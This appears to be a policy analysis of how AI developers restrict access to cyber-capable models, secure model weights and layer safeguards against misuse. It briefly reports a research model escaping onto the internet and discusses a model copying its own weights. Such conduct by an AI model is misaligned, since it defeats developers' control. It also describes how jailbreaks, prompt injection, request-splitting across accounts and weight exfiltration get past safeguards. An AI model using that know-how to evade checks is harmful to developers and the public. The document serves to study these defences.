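By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had a programme for giving security professionals less restricted models. It began as Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove they worked in cyber defence. It also began offering them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused legitimate security work less often, as VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported.

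OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, on 10 August. By then, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The reorganised programme had two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, for work such as scanning code and checking repairs. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version that in testing answered 95 percent of requests for advanced security work. SiliconANGLE noted that Blue did not support checking whether a newly discovered flaw was exploitable, a task OpenAI reserved for Red.

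On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a small group of alpha testers, whose number it didn't give, and then to Daybreak Blue customers. When it released the model two days later, a limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. They would get Astra with its standard safeguards.

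The promised extension to Blue had still not happened in late November. By then, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak listed the following access:

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
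| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI has rated all three models in the second row Critical for cybersecurity. Its practice so far is consistent with a rule that customers need Red approval to use a Critical model with fewer refusals, but it hasn't announced one. It says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue.

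OpenAI's own tests may explain the delay. The exploit results it published for Astra reflect what the model can do with Blue access, not with its standard safeguards. In an August comparison on ExploitBench, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best in the standard setting, although Red is the tier meant for exploit development. Giving Blue customers a less restricted Astra might therefore give many more people access to much of the ability behind its Critical rating.

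### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI restricted its next specialised model more tightly. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop repairs within limits set by a researcher. OpenAI also rates this model Critical. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the restriction to concerns that the model could greatly boost cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

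GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra tuned for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same supporting software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity.

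OpenAI first gave access to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and plans to extend it to all Daybreak Red customers. An approved organisation must pass a check of its security setup. If it uses the API, it must also register the network addresses it will connect from, so a stolen password or access key alone should not be enough to reach the model.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic at first withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the decision on 7 April, gave the reason that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's safety policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision seems to have been a judgement about one model rather than a requirement triggered by a capability tier.

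Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that built or maintained critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By then, the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

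Limiting access to Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, also kept it from people who wanted it for unrelated work, because Anthropic couldn't yet separate that work from the uses it wanted to restrict. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which to its knowledge no developer had built. In the meantime, it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

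Anthropic chose the new partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. 9to5Mac (2026) put the new total at around 200 and reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new partners.

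Later that month, Anthropic divided access in a way closer to OpenAI's, releasing Claude Fable 5 to all users and restricting Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Within days, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company then suspended both models. Governments can therefore narrow access after a developer has widened it, and they can do so by nationality, even though nationality is a poor guide to whether a particular user is trustworthy.

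By 21 August, Mythos 5 was available again. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers could use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs. Putting a powerful model inside a narrower product is another way to limit capability, because customers get the model's findings but can't give it arbitrary requests.

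On 6 October, Anthropic opened applications more widely. It merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's generally available models still block most cybersecurity work.

### How the companies vet users

Both companies ask for more evidence as they remove more safeguards. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Existing individual users had to meet the account-security rules by 1 October 2026 to keep their access. OpenAI normally reserves Red for approved businesses and other organisations.

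OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use and how much they could improve security more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass Daybreak access on to their own customers. They have to switch on the reduced refusals, so approval alone doesn't loosen the safeguards on everything they do.

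Anthropic's tiers follow a similar pattern. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers malware analysis and responding to attacks. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which lets them simulate attacks. Existing Glasswing members move to the third tier, Specialized Access. Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model.

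These checks are good at establishing who someone is and whether a thief could take over their account, but much less useful for predicting what an approved person will do later. Anthropic therefore requires participants to let it retain their data, which it can examine for misuse. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) described this as buying safe access "with surveillance" and noted that the company also becomes the judge of what counts as responsible research. The retained data is itself a security concern, because customers' requests may describe unfixed flaws.

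### Whether the limits help defenders

OpenAI concedes that restricting Astra also stops some businesses and public agencies from fixing their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Honest defenders accept refusals from safeguards that attackers may find a way around. In a post about its partner programme, OpenAI wrote that "too many defenders" still lacked access to the models that could help them.

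The early beneficiaries were also mostly large. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which could learn to use the best tools before smaller competitors had them. OpenAI's partner programme includes Accenture, IBM and several of the biggest accounting and consulting firms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 major security vendors in August. These firms can build the models into services for smaller organisations that would never pass the vetting themselves, but those organisations then have to pay an incumbent.

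Starting with some of these companies makes sense because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the repair benefits, including hospitals without access to Mythos. Giving a thousand hospitals the same early access might produce fewer useful repairs and would give thieves a thousand more accounts to target. This argument is weaker for consultancies, and it doesn't cover software that an organisation has written for itself.

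Both developers have since tried to reach smaller defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on the day of Astra's release, committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. Water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks and open-source projects have priority, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, and in October it began offering open-source projects free scans.

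Early access helps defenders find flaws. Glasswing's first partners reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, and claudenews cites an October figure of 129,000 verified findings. It is less clear how much safer this has made anyone, because verified flaws have not necessarily been repaired, as claudenews points out. When Anthropic (2026) launched its wider Cyber Mission on 8 October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

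Anthropic had reported in June that people could not verify, disclose and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Mozilla began releasing fixes for Firefox soon after OpenAI reported the flaws, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may not be able to keep up. Once a fix is published, attackers can study it to work out the original flaw and then target anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, where the model receives the official fix, suggests that this work is becoming easy to automate.

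On balance, the case for limiting access is strongest for functions that build working attacks. Most defenders can find and repair flaws without these functions, and a criminal would want them more than any others. The case is weaker for code review and help writing repairs, where wider access would ease the bottleneck. OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers roughly follow this distinction for older models, but with Astra, Blue customers still get only the standard safeguards.

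The benefit of early access is also temporary. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, are some months behind the leading closed ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. By that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Glasswing's first partners would have had 8 to 14 months to prepare. An organisation that joined through the October programme would have had 2 to 8 months to find its flaws, repair them and install the repairs.

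## Protecting the model against theft

Halting development, limiting access and mitigating risks all depend on the developer keeping the model's weights secure. A stolen copy comes without filters, monitoring or account checks, and the developer can't recall it. The thief can also carry on training a model that its developer has stopped working on.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need computing power only to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, or basic design, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

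RAND knew of one, or perhaps two, leading models that had leaked beyond recovery. Its examples were a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, both much weaker than today's models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels with their help. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop, and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

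| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor sign-in, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
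| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage, no personal devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

The largest change from SL2 to SL3 is that the developer must also guard against its own staff. SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders, though RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL4, the developer also can't trust ordinary software and hardware at critical points, because state hackers may know of many flaws that nobody else has found.

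A developer can't make up for weak security in one area by spending more in another. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Even if a company encrypts its main copy of the weights perfectly, a thief can steal a less secure copy that it forgot elsewhere.

The experts largely agreed about the controls for SL1 and SL2 but not about those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The controls at the upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. RAND said they were not a complete standard, and it didn't specify which models needed which level.

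### Google DeepMind's mapping and the 2+ standard

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework recommends a minimum security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels. It adopts RAND's goals but not RAND's lists of controls.

| Capability | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be strong enough to steal it |
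| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt and automate their own work |
| Manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops slowly, and society can defend itself |
| AI research, lower level | 3 | A thief could advance faster to more powerful models, though the weights are only part of the system that speeds up research |
| AI research, upper level | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon build far more capable models |

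Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. Testers would also imitate well-resourced attackers, and staff would check training data for signs of tampering.

These are roughly the attackers that RAND assigned to SL3. The controls differ, because Google DeepMind describes level 3 as 2+ with further measures, which may include preventing any one person from getting access alone and stopping data from leaving. A developer at 2+ could therefore vet its employees carefully but still let one of them reach the weights without a colleague's approval.

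Google DeepMind's reason for stopping at 2+ for weapons is incomplete, because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A small terrorist group might be unable to break into Google, but a criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them or post them online. The argument holds only if gangs capable of the theft are rare, or if they would not share the model.

Google DeepMind can also make exceptions to the recommended levels. It can accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because that protection matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Its two Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe harm, have no recommended security level. Google DeepMind says its security may often exceed the recommendations, but its framework doesn't state the level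 it has reached.

### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic has published more than most developers about putting a security standard into practice. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combined safeguards against misuse with protection for the model's weights. Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

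Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was safely below the threshold but had improved on related tests. Anthropic therefore decided to strengthen protections for its next leading model whatever the tests showed. It wanted the controls ready before they were needed, and it expected to find faults that it could fix only by putting the controls into use. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and it would have needed more time to be sure. It said it might remove the extra controls if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

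The standard covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some insiders. It also covered state-sponsored hackers if they used broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that these attackers were already so capable that the model would probably not make them much more dangerous.

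Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it for a limited time. Insiders without that access were classed as "basic". The standard therefore left out the employees who were best placed to steal the model. RAND's SL3 includes insiders without this exception, so the two standards are not equivalent even though both are numbered 3.

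Anthropic introduced the wider exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the change log in the current policy, Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to result from a way around the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy, but it fails if the thief posts the weights online, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded model.

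### The main ASL-3 controls

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Most, including two-party authorisation, were already established practice at other careful companies. An employee who needs the weights has to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. This makes theft harder even for insiders outside the standard's scope, who would need an accomplice or a convincing excuse.

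Other controls limit access to the weights. Anthropic's computers block programs that aren't on an approved list, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews. The company also plants decoys to detect intruders. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range expected under the standard.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. It takes advantage of the size of the weights, which for a frontier model can run to terabytes (a terabyte is a million megabytes). Suppose the weights of Heron, the invented model from the pathogen trial, take up 2 terabytes, and a thief has found a way to send them out:

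time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

At 1,000 megabytes a second, stealing the model takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If the company limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The limit would hardly affect ordinary use, because text is compact. At about 4 bytes for each token (a word or part of a word), 1 megabyte a second still allows 250,000 tokens a second.

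The extra time helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes and every way out has a limit. Anthropic called its first version "preliminary" and expected to reach, "over time", limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Some of RAND's experts considered the method extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and impossible to apply without severely disrupting legitimate work.

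### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that can help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It can change individual controls if the overall protection doesn't weaken. For models that can help develop new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses.

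Anthropic's recommendation to the industry for the second group is much more demanding. Developers should make a strong case that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves have ample money and staff. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. It recommends the same level for models that can automate the work of top research teams. Developers of those models should also be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, using controls that apply even to the company's chief executive.

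Anthropic thinks the most dangerous models need SL4, but it only recommends that level and doesn't commit to reaching it alone, because it thinks much of the benefit depends on other developers doing the same. The level of security it does promise is one it already has. For models that can automate research, it also promises ambitious security research projects and central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats from people or models. These would help it move towards SL4, but a company could complete a research project and still be unable to keep out state hackers.

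### Astra's security controls

In August 2026, OpenAI made work on its Astra model conditional on stricter security controls. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI said it had encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Some of these controls mainly stop people from stealing the model. Others mainly contain it, by preventing it from acting outside the limits its developer has set. Several do both.

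| Control | Use against a thief | Use in containing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoints | A copied file is useless without the key | The model can't run a copy of itself without the key either |
| Isolated environments | An intruder in one system has fewer ways into others | An unauthorised action is less likely to affect other systems |
| Restricted network access | Sending the weights out is harder | The model can reach fewer systems |
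| Restricted tool access | Little direct use | The model can take fewer kinds of action |
| Monitoring | Staff may notice unusual access or copying | Staff can interrupt risky behaviour |

A company can be good at protecting a model's weights from theft and bad at controlling what the model does, or the reverse. Limits on Astra's tools would not stop an engineer with legitimate access from selling its weights. Perfectly encrypted checkpoints would not have prevented OpenAI's September incident, in which a research model got onto the internet and contacted a public chatbot without anyone stealing its weights.

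A model might also try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Google DeepMind notes that protection against thieves helps here too, but RAND didn't design its security levels for this case. A developer can keep many outsiders away from the weights, whereas the model already runs on the developer's machines and may have permission to use some of the developer's tools. The same RAND level may therefore provide less protection against a model than against a person.

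Encryption may not protect a model's weights from a thief who controls the computer running the model, because that computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step. It uses special hardware to protect data even during use. In mid-2024, RAND considered it achievable in the near term but not yet ready for everyday operation.

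OpenAI's two announcements show that it strengthened its security, but they don't give a RAND level for Astra's protection or identify the attackers that protection should stop. It is therefore unclear whether a criminal gang or a state could still steal the model. OpenAI also planned to give outside testers "recommended" controls for high-risk work. Those controls may matter as much as OpenAI's own if the testers have sensitive access.

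### Meta's exception for cost

Both versions of Meta's framework limit the protection of Critical models, but not of High ones, to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Meta had some reason to include "technically feasible." If a model is dangerous enough for a leading state to want it, complete protection may be impossible, and a company shouldn't promise it. But "commercially practicable" concerns what the company is willing to pay or give up. If the purpose of that exception is to avoid wasting money, Meta applied it to the wrong tier, since the theft of a Critical model would do more harm than the theft of a model in a lower tier.

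The 2025 exception was less serious than it looks, because Meta would also have stopped developing a Critical model, so strict security would have disrupted relatively little work. Version 2 keeps the exception's wording, but Meta may now continue development. Meta therefore has a stronger reason to use the exception, since strict security could delay an active and expensive project.

Version 2 is also odd because, read literally, it requires less for Critical models than for High models, which are less dangerous. For High models, Meta requires "heightened access controls" on the weights and "security protections". For Critical models, the table lists only the access controls, although senior managers must oversee them.

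Meta's framework can be read more charitably in two ways. First, Meta may intend the duties for High models to apply to Critical models too, although it doesn't say so. A model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe could presumably also "substantially contribute" to one, so it would also meet the definition of High. Second, under a separate rule, Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If adequate security were too expensive, the exception would then let Meta decline to buy it, but Meta would have to stop development.

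The second reading is more persuasive, because Meta's definition of Critical covers dangers that arise during development, and theft is an obvious one. But the table weakens this reading by allowing development if risks are within undefined "acceptable levels". Meta could resolve the ambiguity by deleting "and commercially practicable" and stating that a Critical model needs at least as much protection as a High one.

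### Why security lags behind the need

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both name SL4 as the security level for some of the most dangerous models, but neither company claims in its framework to have reached it. ASL-3, the most detailed standard that either company says it has put into practice, does not cover theft by states that target Anthropic. Adequate security for the severe tier is therefore still mostly a goal, at least where states are likely to try to steal the model.

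SL5 is further away. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the requirements, aiming to protect AI data centres with as little loss of productivity as possible. It doesn't show that anyone has met those requirements.

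RAND's security levels are also becoming harder to meet, because RAND defined them by the attackers they should stop, and AI is making attackers stronger. Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software within hours or days, an ability that RAND in 2024 associated mainly with well-resourced groups. If criminals get similar models, a company will need better controls to stay at SL3. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws, and Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes in 2025. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend partly on how quickly companies install the repairs.

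Someone could get a similar model even if the weights were perfectly protected. A rival can train an imitation on a model's answers, a method called distillation, without entering the developer's network. Thieves could also steal the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation may be enough to pass some of it on. A thief who had only the methods would still have to pay for training, so stealing the weights remains the quickest way to get the model.

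Strong security slows research because researchers learn about a model by using it, changing it and moving data around. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to perhaps a few dozen people. Others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Letting researchers submit approved tasks without handling the weights would reduce the conflict between security and research, but someone has to build the software, and this approach won't suit every experiment.

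SL5 would make faults harder to diagnose, because engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even if a fault had stopped an important service. A company selling access to its model also has to keep it available online, which conflicts with isolating it. RAND thought that production models would need new kinds of hardware to meet SL5.

RAND also warned that some of the necessary changes, such as redesigning data centres, could take years. This is a problem for frameworks that require better security in response to a test result. OpenAI went from its first doubts about Astra to a public release in 27 days, which is enough time to encrypt files and move jobs but not to rebuild a data centre. To reach the upper security levels, a developer has to start building well before it has a model that needs them.

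## Reducing the remaining risk to a tolerable level

If a developer keeps a model's weights secure, people can use the model only through services the developer controls, and the developer can build safeguards into those services. No safeguard works every time, so some risk remains. The developer has to decide how much risk to accept, then show that the safeguards have reduced it to that level.

### What the developers accept

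Meta sets the most definite target. Its safeguards must reduce the risk from a High or Critical model to "moderate or lower", the level at which a model could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta usually checks this with a threat-modelling exercise, in which reviewers work through how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe with the safeguards in place. They also consider test results, incidents involving similar models and evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

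OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each way the harm could occur, its staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure how well each one works, and set an "efficacy threshold" that it should reach. The framework suggests metrics, such as how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), but it doesn't set required values for them.

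OpenAI used to judge safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, but it dropped this method in 2025 and called it "flawed". This was probably because a protected model can fail a capability test just by refusing the questions, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. The trial of Heron, the invented model from the pathogen example, avoided this problem because the volunteers did their best to get around the safeguards.

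Google DeepMind asks whether its safeguards have brought the added likelihood of harm down to an "acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". For misuse, the test applies only to external releases, so the company can use a model internally or develop it further without passing this test.

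Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each of its capability thresholds, and it discusses the risks of its own models in regular reports.

| Developer | Target for the remaining risk | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | No higher than for a "moderate or lower" model | Some test scores, against minimums that Meta has published |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Published test results, but without a pass mark |
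| Google DeepMind | The added likelihood of harm is at an "acceptable level" | Any evidence the company publishes, but without a pass mark |
| Anthropic | A strong argument that the system is safe | The reasoning in its risk reports |

Outsiders can check Meta's target more fully than the others, but only in part. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases widely. The report should give the model's rating before safeguards and the evidence for its rating afterwards, and explain how Meta decided that the safeguards were adequate. Meta may redact details but should explain why. A reader could follow Meta's reasoning for lowering a model's rating from High to moderate, but couldn't repeat the threat modelling, because Meta doesn't publish the detailed steps of its scenarios.

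Google DeepMind's standard also depends on what its rivals have released. If another company already offers an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is the "boiling frog" problem again, and two companies could each use the other's model to justify releasing their own.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

OpenAI planned for harm from people misusing Astra and from Astra doing something harmful that nobody asked for. A criminal might use Astra to attack a well-defended system, or Astra might break into one on its own while trying to finish an ordinary task. OpenAI's catastrophic misuse scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

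Misuse by criminals and misbehaviour by the model itself call for different safeguards. A well-trained model can refuse to help a criminal, but if the model itself misbehaves, the developer needs other systems to watch it and limit what it can reach. Checking customers' identities doesn't help if the model goes beyond an honest customer's instructions, or if it misbehaves during development, before there are any customers.

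Some attacks combine the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The user is honest and the attacker doesn't need an account, so neither identity checks nor bans would stop the attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 such attacks on OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that when Gray Swan had 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol.

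### Training the model to refuse

A developer's first safeguard against misuse is to train the model to decline dangerous requests or answer them harmlessly. The developer then attacks the model with jailbreaks and trains it further on similar attacks.

In OpenAI's test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI tested the models alone, without the filters that protect its public services. It used a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models that had been told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not have learned to refuse them just by training on that model's attacks.

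The comparison is still biased in Astra's favour, because the prompts were designed to beat older models. The bias is clearer in the biology results. On jailbreaks for high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8 percent and Astra 97.3 percent. In a separate test that drew on real conversations, synthetic examples and earlier attacks, Sol responded safely to 94.3 percent of the most severe biology requests and Astra to 99.8 percent. Sol was much safer in general than its jailbreak score suggests. A criminal with a new method might also get past Astra more often than the prompts in the cybersecurity test did, which succeeded 8.5 percent of the time.

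OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which the attacker reads the model's answers and adjusts its approach over several turns. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attacks. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, although OpenAI had trained it against quite different attackers.

Refusal training also makes the model less useful. Astra refused 2.2 percent of harmless biology requests, twice Sol's rate. Few requests are affected, but they come mostly from students and scientists.

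### Filters on requests and answers

Filters are separate systems that check what goes into a model and what comes out. They can catch a dangerous request that the model has failed to refuse. OpenAI uses several with Astra:

1. A fast classifier checks each conversation to see whether it concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.
2. If it does, a slower model compares the content with a list of dangers and blocks any answer it considers high-risk.
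3. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's activations, the numbers inside the model that change as it writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.

The filters are stricter than Astra's own refusals. They can block help that has both good and bad uses, such as advice on a failed experiment with a respiratory virus, unless the customer has special access.

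OpenAI tested Astra and its filters together. In one part of the testing, just running Astra under automated attack took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards, which customers can't see. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. But the testing found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, so OpenAI added protections against them.

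Four outside companies then tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. They had more information than a customer would, including which safeguard had blocked each attempt. Their failure is good evidence that a serious jailbreak is hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exists. OpenAI expects any model of this kind will probably have some "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

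### Acting against accounts

A refusal barely hinders an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI therefore reviews accounts whose activity looks risky, first with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers. It can monitor an account more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, remove its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, or ban it. A business that gives many people access to the model can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

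An attacker can respond by splitting a harmful project into requests that look innocent. For example, one account might ask how a program handles memory while another asks for help with a crash. OpenAI now also monitors high-risk users for abuse that shows up only across several conversations, but it may not know that two accounts belong to the same person.

### How the layers combine

Each of these layers will miss some attacks, so a developer relies on a later layer to catch what an earlier one missed. Suppose that 8.5 percent of attacks get past Astra's refusals, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity test. Suppose also that a filter misses a tenth of those. The tenth is an invented figure, since OpenAI's results don't give an equivalent one. The chance that a single attack succeeds is then:

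0.085 × 0.10 = 0.0085, or 0.85 percent

That sounds safe until the attacker tries again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0085)ⁿ

An attacker who makes 100 attempts against Astra has about a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Because Astra refuses more reliably than Sol, an attacker facing the same filter would need about 81 attempts to have an even chance of success against Astra, compared with about 17 against Sol. The 57 percent estimate is uncertain because it is based on a limited set of test prompts. It ranges from about 43 to 69 percent across OpenAI's 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate.

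The risk is higher if the two layers tend to fail together. For example, an attack that disguises a request as fiction might get past both the model and the filter. If the filter misses half of the attacks that get past the model, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises to 4.25 percent, and an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

| Assumptions | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
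|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses a tenth of what gets past the model | 0.85% | 100 | 57% |
| Filter misses half of what gets past the model | 4.25% | 100 | 99% |
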